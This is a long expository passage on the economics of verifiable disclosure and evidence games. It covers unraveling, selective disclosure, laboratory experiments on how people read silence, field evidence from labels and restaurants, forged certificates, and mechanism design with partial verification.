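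Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if outcomes can't be negative and there is some chance of evidence, the firm is always worth at least half of the best attainable average. Let F be the average value of the project she chooses, G the best available average, and v the value the market assigns when she stays silent. Her choice affects her payoff only when she has evidence, and she then gets the larger of the outcome and v. The best project would give her at least G on average, so the one she chooses must too. The larger of the outcome and v is never more than their sum, so her average payoff is at most F + v, and G is therefore at most F + v. The market never values silence above the project's average, so v is at most F, and G is at most 2F.

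The loss can come very close to half. Suppose one project pays 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, another pays a sure 1.98, and evidence arrives with probability 1%. If the market expects the manager to choose the lottery, it values a silent firm at about 0.99. When evidence arrives, the lottery brings her 1.98 on average, no less than the sure project, so she has no reason to switch, even though the lottery's average payoff is only 1. The guarantee improves if she also cares about the true outcome. If she puts a quarter of the weight on the outcome and the rest on the market's estimate, the firm is worth at least 75% of the best attainable.

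A rival who wants a low estimate creates the opposite problem. Suppose that only the rival can get evidence, and the manager chooses between a sure 3 and an even gamble on 10 or 0. If the market expects her to take the sure 3, it values the result at 3 when no one shows evidence. Gambling can't get her more than 3, because she can't prove a 10, and it gets her 0 whenever the rival proves a failure. So she takes the sure 3, even though the gamble is worth 5 on average, and she would do the same if the prize were a thousand. If she and the rival are equally likely to have evidence, the two distortions cancel.

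### Results that nobody knows are missing

A sender with many results can mislead by showing only the best one. Suppose a useful drug passes a trial 80% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time by luck. If a company ran one trial, a pass multiplies the odds that the drug is useful by 16. If it ran twenty and shows only one pass, that multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, because a useless drug would pass at least one of twenty trials 64% of the time. The reader sees the same genuine document in both cases.

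Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study a sender who can show some but not all of its information. In a simple version, a product has three attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad, and its value is the number of good ones. The seller has time to prove only one. If sellers show any good attribute, chosen arbitrarily, the buyer learns only that at least one is good and estimates the value at 1.71.

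In a more informative equilibrium, sellers show the first good attribute on the list. A seller who proves the first gets an estimate of 2. One who proves the second gets 1.5, because the buyer infers that the first is bad, and one who proves the third gets 1. Showing the earliest good attribute earns a seller the highest estimate it can get, so no seller has a reason to deviate. The buyer's average squared error falls from 0.43 to 0.31, although each seller still proves just one attribute. Fishman and Hagerty show that, under certain conditions, a rule restricting which attributes sellers can choose to show also makes disclosures more informative.

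This buyer knows how long the list is, but Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a reader who doesn't. They have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and delay or conceal the results, even though the law requires them to report. They give the example of Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. They note that outright falsification is less common and usually brings harsher penalties.

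In this model, the sender first runs an experiment whose result everyone sees. It can then run more experiments in private, up to a limit that only it knows, and show whichever results it likes. If the reader knew the limit, silence could not hide bad news. A sender known to be able to run three more experiments could run three uninformative ones and show all three results, which would prove that it had hidden nothing.

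Suppose instead that the reader is unsure of the limit. A drug is good with probability one-sixth. The reader chooses 0 if the chance that the drug is good is below one-third, 2 if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and 3 if it is higher. The sender wants the reader to choose a high number. If private experiments were impossible, the sender's best public test would give a positive result for every good drug and for 40% of the bad ones. A positive result would raise the chance that the drug is good to exactly one-third, just enough for the reader to choose 2. Half of all drugs would test positive, so the reader's action would average 1.

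Now suppose half of senders can run one private experiment. After a positive public result, such a sender can privately test whether the drug is good, then show the answer if it is and hide it otherwise. If the reader did not account for this, the action would rise from 2 to 3 for good drugs and stay at 2 for bad ones. But a reader who does account for it sees only a one-in-five chance that the drug is good when a positive public result comes with nothing added, and chooses 0. The original plan therefore no longer works, even for senders who cannot run private experiments. Under a formula that Dai and colleagues derive, the sender's best possible average is now 0.875.

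The chance to investigate further in private hurts the sender only if there is something left to gain after the public result. In the earlier case of the prosecutor, a conviction is already his best outcome, so that chance needn't hurt him. The reader must also be uncertain enough about the limit. If the reader is almost sure of it, the sender has an equilibrium that is almost as good as if private experiments were impossible.

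Hidden trials do not always leave the reader knowing less. If the limit could be any of infinitely many numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the whole truth in its public experiment, because the reader would assume the worst about anything vaguer.

### Readers who expect more evidence

In the Dye model, raising q, the probability that the sender has evidence, lowers the value of silence. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) extends this result to senders who may hold many pieces of evidence and can show any subset of them. For instance, a prosecutor who has DNA results and a witness can present only the witness and look the same as a prosecutor who has no DNA results.

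Rappoport compares two readers by looking at every pair of sender types in which one can pass for the other by withholding evidence. One reader expects more evidence than the other if, for every such pair, it considers the type with more evidence relatively more likely than the other reader does. Assuming the two sides play the equilibrium that is best for the reader, Rappoport proves that the reader who expects more evidence responds at least as unfavorably to every type of sender, whatever the reader's preferences are. Conversely, if both readers consider the same types possible and one is less favorable to the sender under all possible preferences, that reader must expect more evidence. A sender therefore does at least as well with a reader who expects less evidence, however much evidence the sender actually has.

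A reader can expect more evidence on average and still be less suspicious of silence. One juror might think a prosecutor is equally likely to have found no witnesses, one or two, while a second juror puts the chances at 30%, 20% and 50%. The second juror expects more witnesses on average (1.2 instead of 1) but thinks one witness is less likely relative to none. If prosecutors with something to hide have mostly found a single unhelpful witness, the second juror will be less suspicious of a prosecutor's silence.

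The same reasoning applies if some senders are honest and always show everything they have. The more honest senders the reader expects, the less likely it is that the sender of an incomplete file withheld something, and the better every strategic sender does.

Rappoport connects his result to what legal researchers call the "CSI effect", after the television series about forensic investigators. A 2009 study by Donald Shelton, Young Kim and Gregg Barak found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. The theory predicts this if those jurors expect more forensic evidence to exist and wonder why the prosecutor hasn't shown it. They might also be less persuaded by the evidence they do see.

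## Do people treat silence as bad news?

Economists have run experiments to test whether readers are as skeptical as the theory assumes. In most of them, people treat silence as bad news but underestimate how bad it is. Senders notice this and hide more than the theory predicts.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015; final version 2021), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used a game almost identical to the 1-to-5 example. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in random, anonymous pairs, for a total of 7,290 pairings. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. The receiver earned 110 points for a perfect guess and 90 for a guess off by one. Whatever the true number was,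 the sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1.

In theory, every sender with a 2 or better reports it, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1. The actual senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s. The receivers' guesses after silence depended on which version of the game they played:

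| Version | Average guess after silence | True average after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback after every round, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 |

All three guesses are well above 1, but a guess of 1 would have been too low because only about half of the silent senders had a 1. Another third had a 2, and the rest had something higher. In the first version, the average guess was 1.24 above the theoretical guess. Receivers were right to guess 0.73 higher, given what senders were actually hiding, and the remaining 0.51 was their mistake.

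### Why hiding a 2 paid

Without feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 or 2.28 on average after silence, so a sender did better on average by hiding a 2 and reporting a 3. Senders understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, their answers averaged 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, and more than 85% of their decisions to report or hide made sense given their own answers. Hiding a 2 gained them little, though, because receivers who saw a 2 also guessed slightly too high, at 2.20 or 2.24 on average.

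Receivers understood senders less well. When roles were fixed, they thought senders had reported 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Receivers who think senders usually hide 2s and 3s will overestimate the number a silent sender holds. Receivers still made this mistake when roles changed, so even people who had hidden low numbers themselves misread the silence of others.

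The same thing happened when Jin and colleagues had another 84 people play with numbers from 1 to 10. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, but the true average was 2.62. Senders therefore did better on average by hiding even a 3, and they reported only 41% of their 3s.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated the five-number game without feedback, with 60 students at the University of Maryland. After silence, receivers guessed 2.25 on average, when the true average was 1.79. This is very close to the original result.

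### Naivety, confusion or generosity

A receiver might also guess too high because they misunderstand the game or want the sender to earn more. To measure these effects, Jin and colleagues first looked at rounds in which the sender had reported the number. Receivers already knew the answer in those rounds, so the researchers attributed wrong guesses to confusion or generosity.

In the version with fixed roles, the researchers set aside five of the 57 receivers because those five had got most of the reported numbers wrong. Among the rest, they estimated that about 11% of guesses were random and that generosity affected about 3%. They then asked how much of the error after silence random guessing and generosity could explain.

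By a rough calculation, random guessing and generosity can't fully explain why the guesses were too high. Suppose that the five receivers who were set aside always guessed at random, which brings the share of random guesses to about a fifth. Random guesses average 3. If everyone else had guessed the true average of 1.73, the overall average would have been about 1.98. Generosity would have added roughly 0.05, bringing it to about 2.03, but the actual average was 2.24.

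Jin and colleagues attribute the remainder to naivety. A fully naive receiver ignores the sender's reasons for staying silent and still thinks that all five numbers are equally likely. It is hard to tell how naive the receivers were as a group, because guesses moved in half-point steps and people with quite different beliefs could make the same guess. The best estimate for this version puts the group's beliefs anywhere from 4% to 59% of the way from correct to fully naive. Individually, most receivers seemed either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all.

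### What feedback changed

In the version with feedback, both players learned the secret number and their own payoff after each round. Over the first 15 rounds, receivers guessed 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. Over the last 15, they guessed 1.50 when the true average was 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. Senders also learned to report more of their 2s. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

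When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one more decision, receivers did little better, falling about 9% short of the best payoff they could expect, compared with 10.5% before. After the 45 rounds, some participants also saw how often senders in their session had reported each number, but this didn't lower their guesses about silent senders' numbers.

Receivers improved when they learned immediately and repeatedly that they had overrated a particular silent sender. Jin and colleagues point out that only some products give buyers this kind of feedback. People know whether a cereal is crunchy as soon as they eat it, but they learn little from a meal about how clean the kitchen was.

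Repeated experience may also explain why some earlier asset-market experiments came closer to full disclosure. In 1989, Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey ran auctions in which sellers could reveal what they knew about an item at no cost. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) reports that the sellers learned to reveal more over 16 to 22 rounds, though never everything. Jin and colleagues caution that bidders' own biases can also affect what sellers disclose in auctions. Some later market experiments included sellers who might have no information, as in Dye's model, and Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with the theory.

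### When senders don't follow the chain

Unraveling can also fail because of the senders. Benndorf and colleagues removed naive receivers by having a computer set the payoffs. Six players acted as workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, which everyone knew. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus a fee, while those who concealed it earned the average productivity of all the workers who concealed theirs. In theory, everyone reveals except the worker with a productivity of 200.

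When revealing carried a fee of 100, only 55% of the top five workers revealed, and in 11 groups the worker worth 448 never did. That worker earns 348 by revealing. Concealing pays 324 if all four better workers reveal, but 386 if the worker worth 510 also conceals. Revealing therefore makes sense only for someone who trusts the others to reveal. Fewer than half of the 510s revealed, so the 448s were mostly right not to count on it.

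Benndorf and colleagues then made the reasoning easier by lowering the fee to 28 and by letting players watch one another's choices and change their own for five minutes.

| Fee | Share revealing, choices hidden | Share revealing, choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 67% |
| 28 | 78% | 95% |

The statistical evidence of an effect is stronger for the fee than for visible choices. With both changes, nearly everyone revealed their information. This means the players could follow the chain of disclosures when they didn't have to predict each step.

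Senders can also expect too much skepticism. In another version of their game, Farina and Leccese gave each sender two secret numbers and let them report both, one or neither. In 37% of rounds, senders reported one number and hid the other, usually the lower one. They expected this to look more suspicious than hiding both, predicting that receivers would guess 1.75 for the hidden number, compared with 1.97 if they hid both. Senders reported 33% of their 1s and 2s, twice the rate in the one-number game.

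But receivers didn't become more suspicious. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, higher than in the one-number game, and they treated the two decisions as unrelated. So the senders had revealed more low numbers than was good for them.

### Vague messages and outside news

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, let senders give vague but true messages. They represent each game as a graph, with arrows from each type to the types it would like to pass for. In the 1-to-5 game, every arrow points to a higher number. In other games the arrows can form a loop, and the receiver then can't single out a worst type in the loop.

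Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others were vague. Receivers paid attention to the evidence and did better in games without loops, and senders did better in games with loops. This fits the theory's claim that a skeptical receiver needs a worst type to assume. Participants may not have worked out the whole equilibrium, since their behavior was largely consistent with a simpler process of ruling out obviously bad choices one after another.

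Good news from another source can make silence more attractive to senders. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's information. When the signal was favorable, receivers guessed higher after silence, and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it changed receivers' beliefs but was too noisy to replace the missing disclosure.

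### Showing the best of many results

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues compared silence with cherry-picking in an experiment with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and it contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In red urns, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in yellow urns. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of those balls. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had, and estimated the chance that the urn was red. The sender wanted this estimate to be high.

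When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is the right answer if every sender with an A shows it. When the sender could choose one ball out of 50, receivers who saw an A still said 64%. If every sender shows the best ball available, the chance should be almost exactly 50%, because more than 99% of 50-ball draws from a yellow urn include at least one A.

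Some of that remaining trust was justified, because a minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", refused to mislead. They made up 17% of senders in the version where senders could show three of 50 balls. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who showed their best balls whatever the urn's color.

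Even after allowing for these senders, receivers were too optimistic. Their estimates were about 10 percentage points too high both when they saw one ball chosen from 50 and when a sender with a single ball showed nothing. When that sender showed the ball, their estimates were only 5 points too high. So receivers misjudged selected evidence about as badly as silence. They also saw selected evidence more often, because senders with 50 balls almost always had something good to show, while senders with one ball hid it about a third of the time. A rule requiring senders with 50 balls to show one would therefore have changed almost nothing.

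### Salad dressing, restaurants and films

Salad dressing labels in the United States provided a field test of unraveling in which disclosure was cheap and credible. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared sales before and after the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat, so unraveling had started but stopped partway.

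Mathios found that sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly after the law required them to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, they would have learned nothing new from the labels on the fattest ones. So the assumption that readers are skeptical seems to have failed here. Some shoppers may also not have thought about fat until they saw a label.

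In a 2020 study that Benndorf and colleagues summarize, house sellers lowered their asking prices only once they had to disclose their homes' energy efficiency. The effect was stronger for sellers who hadn't disclosed it before.

Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard and let them decide whether to post it. Jin and colleagues report that many restaurants posted theirs only when they had to, and Benndorf and colleagues report that restaurants with better inspection results were more likely to post them. Diners may be too trusting here because they get little feedback. But *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) also presents evidence of countersignaling, in which a sender with a good reputation stays silent to stand apart from those who need to prove themselves. If that happens, the theory's assumption that every good sender gains by disclosing also fails.

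Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which the industry calls a "cold opening". Jin and colleagues describe work from 2012 by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, who found that studios did this with their weaker films and that audiences didn't fully take this into account. Audiences can't have doubted that the studio had something to show, because it obviously had the film. They may not have noticed that there were no reviews. In the laboratory, the receiver saw a blank space on the screen where a silent sender's number would have been, but a filmgoer has to look for reviews to discover that there aren't any.

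## What happens to full disclosure once evidence can be forged?

In the disclosure experiments, senders could stay silent, be vague or pick out their best results, but the rules didn't let them report a number they didn't have. The damage from lifting that restriction depends on how much better than its true quality a sender can appear.

### Passing for something better

In a variant of the 1-to-5 game, every sender sends a number, and the sender's true quality limits which numbers it can send. If it can send its true quality or any lower number, the numbers work like the earlier threshold certificates, so full disclosure still occurs.

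Now suppose each sender can also send the number one above its own, so that a 3 can send "4" but not "5". In one equilibrium, everyone exaggerates by one except the 5s, who have no higher number to send. The receiver expects this, so it reads "2" as a 1, "3" as a 2 and "4" as a 3. Both the 4s and the 5s send "5", so it reads that as 4.5. A 3 would get a higher estimate by sending "5" but can't, and sending any number below "4" would get it a lower one.

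If every sender can send every number, the numbers are bare claims again, and every message in use is worth the prior average of 3. The cases in between follow the same pattern, with everyone exaggerating as far as they can:

| Steps a sender can exaggerate | Estimates for a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.1 |
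| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |

Only imitating higher types does damage here; imitating lower ones is harmless. A little exaggeration does very little damage, because the receiver can subtract what it expects, except at the top of the scale. Ben-Porath and colleagues showed that full disclosure requires each type to have a message that no lower type can send. If types can exaggerate by one step, the 4s can use "5" as that message, but the 5s would need a "6". If the scale had a "6", the 5s would send it and the receiver could again learn every type, even though every number sent would be false.

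The top of the scale has the same effect when the sender can tell any lie but incurs a penalty for each one. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), low types separate and high types pool, while *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) finds that even small penalties can bring communication close to full revelation.

The table shows the most natural equilibrium in each case, though not always the only one. For example, when senders can exaggerate by one step, the 3s, 4s and 5s could all send "4", which the receiver would correctly value at 4. If the receiver also valued an unexpected "5" at 4, no sender would have a reason to send "5".

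### What happens to honest senders

When evidence can be forged, an honest sender can no longer prove that the receiver's estimate is too low. In the game where senders can exaggerate by one step, an honest sender whose true value is 4 sends "4" and gets an estimate of 3. Only a false "5" would raise the estimate. An honest sender whose value is 5 gets an estimate of 4.5 and cannot raise it.

The receiver can do worse when only some senders are honest than when everyone exaggerates. Suppose half of the senders at each quality refuse to send a false number, and the receiver can't tell which half. A "3" now comes equally often from honest senders of quality 3 and exaggerating senders of quality 2, so the receiver reads it as 2.5. An honest sender of quality 3 is rated 2.5, while one who exaggerates is rated 3.5. The receiver's average squared error rises to about 0.22, more than twice what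 it was when everyone exaggerated. It would be lowest if everyone told the truth.

All of this assumes that the receiver knows how far senders can exaggerate. A receiver who takes the numbers at face value overrates every project below a 5 by one point, which raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.8. The laboratory receivers who gave silent senders too much credit might well make this mistake too.

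### Rules that work only if people exaggerate

A receiver that sets a rule in advance (a "principal" in economics) has to allow for exaggeration in the same way. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied what a principal can achieve when the sender's true type limits what the sender can report. Strausz (2017) restates their best-known example, a three-type version of the one-step game, in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*.

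Types 1 and 2 can each report their own type or the next one up, and type 3 can only report "3". All three want to be accepted, but the principal wants to accept only 2s and 3s. It can do this by accepting only those who report "3", because the 2s can exaggerate to "3" and the 1s can't. If it also accepted "2", the 1s would report "2" and get in. More generally, no rule that gets the 2s to report "2" can separate them from the 1s, who can make the same report and be treated the same way.

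This was a surprise because designers of rules usually rely on the revelation principle. It says that for any rule, some rule under which everyone reports truthfully achieves the same outcome, so the designer needs to search only among truthful rules. Green and Laffont characterized the limits on reporting under which the principle still holds. Their nested range condition requires that if one type can pass for another, it can also send everything the other can send. The three-type example violates this condition because a 1 can pass for a 2 but can't send the "3" that a 2 can send.

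In the 1-to-5 game, the condition holds when nobody can exaggerate and when everybody can send anything, but it fails when the limit on exaggeration is one, two or three steps. The realistic cases in the middle are therefore harder to analyze than the two extremes. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and a sender who wants the same thing whatever its type. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

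Strausz recovers a truthful rule by separating what the sender claims from what it has to show. The sender first states its type, which proves nothing by itself because any sender can claim any type. The rule then requires a particular message for the stated type. A 2 truthfully says that it is a 2 and must then show a "3", which a 1 claiming to be a 2 can't produce. Senders now state their types honestly, although the documents they show are as inflated as before.

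An employer who knows that candidates round their experience up by a year can correct for this by asking for four years when the job needs three. This works only if every candidate can round up by a year and none can round up by much more.

### Forgeries that pass some of the time

So far, each type either could or could not send a given message, but a forger usually has only some chance of success. If every type has even a one-in-a-million chance of producing a passable "5", the worst type able to send a "5" is a 1. A receiver who always assumed the worst would then ignore every certificate, including the genuine ones. For messages that senders actually use, a skeptical receiver should instead weigh how often each type sends them.

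Suppose that in the 1-to-5 game with exact certificates, every sender below a 5 gets one attempt at forging a "5". The forgery passes one time in ten, and a sender whose forgery fails shows its own certificate without penalty. There are then 0.4 forged "5"s on average for every genuine one, and a receiver who sees a "5" estimates 4.29. Each genuine 5 loses 0.71, which equals the average combined gain of the four lower types. The receiver's estimates are still right on average, so every point a forger gains comes from a sender with a genuine certificate.

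Yes-or-no decisions can amplify this loss. For illustration, let a share p of projects be good, and let every good project have a certificate. The sender of a bad project always tries a copy, which passes with probability φ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project with a certificate is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)φ)

Suppose a fifth of projects are good, and the receiver gains 1 by accepting a good project and loses 1 by accepting a bad one. The receiver will then accept a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be good.

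| Forgery rate (φ) | Chance that a certified project is good | Share of projects with a certificate | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 21% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 60% | 0 (rejects all) |
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% | 0 (rejects all) |

The receiver's gain shrinks steadily until φ reaches 0.25 and is zero from there on. Senders of good projects are unaffected below 0.25, because the receiver still accepts all their projects. Above that rate the receiver accepts none of them, even though their certificates are genuine. Forgers also lose when φ crosses 0.25, since nearly a quarter of bad projects are accepted just below that rate and none just above it. Each forger would still try, because one more forgery makes no visible difference to a certificate's value as evidence.

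The forgery rate that a receiver can tolerate depends on how rare good projects are and how sure it needs to be. If it needs a belief of at least b, the condition is

φ ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − b) / b)

| Share of projects that are good | Needs 50% certainty | Needs 90% certainty | Needs 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any rate | 11% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 2.8% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

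A certificate good enough for ordinary use can therefore be useless for picking out something rare. These limits also assume that every good project has a certificate. If only half do, the tolerable rates are half as high.

Forgery doesn't always have such an abrupt effect. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a principal who must choose one of several projects and relies on a sender who knows how profitable each one is but has its own preferences. In one example, a technology firm wants good programmers, but its hiring committee prefers candidates with good social skills. The firm might as well choose at random if the committee can lie freely, but it can do better if the committee has to support its claims with certificates, which it can hide but not fake.

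With two candidates, the firm's best rule is to make one always eligible and the other eligible only if their certificates show skill at or above a cutoff. The committee then picks whichever eligible candidate it prefers. If the committee's preferences are unrelated to programming skill, the best cutoff is the average skill. If skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the person hired under this rule has an average skill of 0.5625, compared with 0.5 under a random choice.

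We can add forgery to this example by letting the committee fake the required certificates with probability φ when the candidate falls short. The firm's average is then 0.5625 − φ/16, which falls steadily to 0.5 at φ = 1. The firm has to hire someone, and the cutoff helps a little as long as it screens out some weak candidates. With the certified projects, by contrast, the receiver can decline, and does so once forgery is likely enough.

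### A second certificate

A receiver who finds one certificate too weak can ask for two. How much this helps depends on whether someone who can forge one can also forge the other.

Suppose that a fifth of projects are good, as before, and that φ is 0.3. A single certificate raises the chance that a project is good to 0.45, so the receiver rejects it. If two certificates come from separate sources and a forger's chances of faking each are independent, both forgeries pass with probability φ², or 0.09, and the chance that the project is good rises to 0.74. If both certificates come from the same source, anyone who can fake one can fake the other. Both forgeries then pass with probability 0.3, and the second certificate leaves the chance that the project is good at 0.45.

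Most real cases fall in between. Suppose one in ten bad senders controls everyone who issues certificates, so all of its forgeries pass. For the rest, each forgery passes independently with probability 2/9, so the overall chance that a single forgery passes is still 0.3.

| Certificates shown | Chance of a good project if forgers need separate luck | If one bad sender in ten controls every issuer | If one hand writes them all |
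|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

In the middle column, the chance never gets above 0.714, however many certificates the sender shows. Extra certificates screen out the forgers who depend on luck, but they don't affect the one in ten who control the issuers. A receiver who needs to be 90% sure should try to find out who controls the issuers instead of asking for a sixth certificate.

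Doubt about the forgery rate has a similar effect. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has found a perfect way to copy certificates and every bad sender uses it, and a 70% chance that copying is impossible. With one certificate, only the average forgery rate matters, so the receiver rejects the project, just as it would if φ were known to be 0.3. A second certificate doesn't help if the method works on every kind. Good projects go unfunded even if the receiver has never seen a forgery and none exist.

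A difference in appearance doesn't justify multiplying two documents' forgery rates. An invoice and a delivery note have different layouts and signatures, but if the same clerk prints both, they count as one piece of evidence. Two copies of the same form can count separately if they come from people who don't know each other and have no reason to cooperate.

### Senders who choose what to find out

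In Escudé's model, the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender knows under a wide class of limits on misreporting, including coarse grades and thresholds, which let some types pass for others. This seems at first to conflict with the earlier results, but unlike the senders in those models, Escudé's sender starts out ignorant and decides in secret what to find out.

We can read his main example as being about a project. Both sides start out believing there is a 25% chance that the project is good. The sender can investigate as much or as little as it likes for free. It then either stays silent or shows a certificate, which it can get only if its findings put the chance at 50% or more. The sender's payoff is 0 if the receiver ends up putting the chance below 40%, 1 if between 40% and 80%, and 3 if at 80% or higher.

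If the receiver could watch the investigation, the sender would choose a test that about 31% of projects pass, with a pass meaning an 80% chance of being good. That would earn the sender 0.94 on average. This plan fails when the investigation is secret, because the sender could loosen the test so that half of all projects pass and a pass means only a 50% chance of being good. A pass would still qualify for the certificate, and the receiver couldn't see the difference. The receiver therefore has to treat the certificate as showing only a 50% chance, the lowest that qualifies. The sender then runs the looser test and earns 0.5 on average. It can't loosen the test further, because a pass would no longer qualify for the certificate.

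The receiver now knows everything the sender knows, but the sender knows little. Escudé proves that this happens in every equilibrium where the receiver's beliefs vary enough to affect the sender's payoff. The sender's findings are always the worst ones consistent with the message it then sends, so the receiver's skeptical beliefs are correct.

In the 1-to-5 game with one step of exaggeration, information is lost because senders of quality 4 and 5 both exist and both send "5". Senders can't choose their quality in that game. In the covert-learning model, a sender who discovered an 80% chance would get no more credit than one who discovered 50%, so the sender doesn't investigate hard enough to discover 80%, and the two findings never end up behind the same report. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Escudé notes that full revelation under such limits would typically fail if the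 sender's information were given. Misreporting therefore still hurts the receiver in this model, but through poorer investigation instead of poorer communication.

Enough forgery also stops information from flowing reliably in this model. Suppose a sender whose findings put the chance at only 30% could get the certificate too. The skeptical receiver would read the certificate as 30%, which is below the 40% the sender needs, so the sender might as well not investigate. For information to flow reliably, the sender must have at least one message that leaves it better off than the starting belief does, even when the receiver assumes the worst. Bare claims never meet this condition, so a sender that can make only bare claims does best by learning nothing and telling the receiver nothing.

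The model also leaves out forgeries that pass only some of the time. In the model, a sender's findings alone determine which messages it can send, but if forgery depends on luck, two senders with the same findings can have different options. The result therefore covers certificates with known loopholes, but not certificates that can be forged only with some probability.

Within those limits, the choice of what to make provable affects how thoroughly the sender investigates. If the sender can also get a certificate for findings of 90% or more, it runs a stricter test, which about 28% of projects pass, and earns 0.83 on average. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive proof is hard. The sender then has no use for a partial result, so it finds out for certain whether the project is good and reveals the answer, earning 0.75. A receiver who wants a thorough investigation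 may therefore be better off without certificates for partial success.

### Hard proof alongside soft claims

Most senders can both show documents and make claims without proof. *Communication via Hard and Soft Information* (Dasgupta 2023) studies a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, and who can either prove the truth exactly or send messages that prove nothing. All the unproven claims the sender actually makes must again be worth the same to the sender, so the sender proves the truth when doing so is worth more than those claims and otherwise makes one of them.

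In the 1-to-5 game, readers learn nothing more from unproven claims, because unraveling leads everyone except the 1s to show proof. If forgers can copy that proof perfectly, it is no more informative than a claim, and readers go back to estimating 3 for everyone.

Hard proof can also undermine bare claims that helped the sender. In another of Escudé's examples, the receiver's belief starts at 50%. The sender gets 0 if that belief ends up below 40%, 2 if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and 3 if it is at least 80%. When the sender can make only bare claims, it says that it knows nothing, the receiver stays at 50%, and the sender gets 2.

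Now suppose the sender can get a certificate, but only if its findings put the chance at 90% or more. If the receiver still believed a sender who claimed to know nothing, the sender would investigate in secret, show the certificate if the news was good, and claim ignorance if it wasn't. The receiver expects this, so it takes a claim of ignorance as proof that the news was bad. The sender's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.67. Promising not to investigate wouldn't restore it to 2, because the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept the promise.

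## What can the receiver gain by fixing rules and checking claims?

Many receivers decide how they will treat evidence before they see any. An employer lists the documents that applicants must send, and a tax office announces what happens to people who file false returns. Economists use the term "commitment" for the power to bind oneself to such a rule. Commitment sometimes gets senders to reveal evidence they would otherwise withhold, though less often than one might expect.

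### Asking for the whole file

The most obvious rule is to ask senders their type and demand all the evidence that type would have. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, no more elaborate rule does better if the evidence satisfies normality, meaning that each type has a single message that proves as much as all its messages together. A sender who can hand over a complete file meets this condition, but the pianist with time for only one piece does not.

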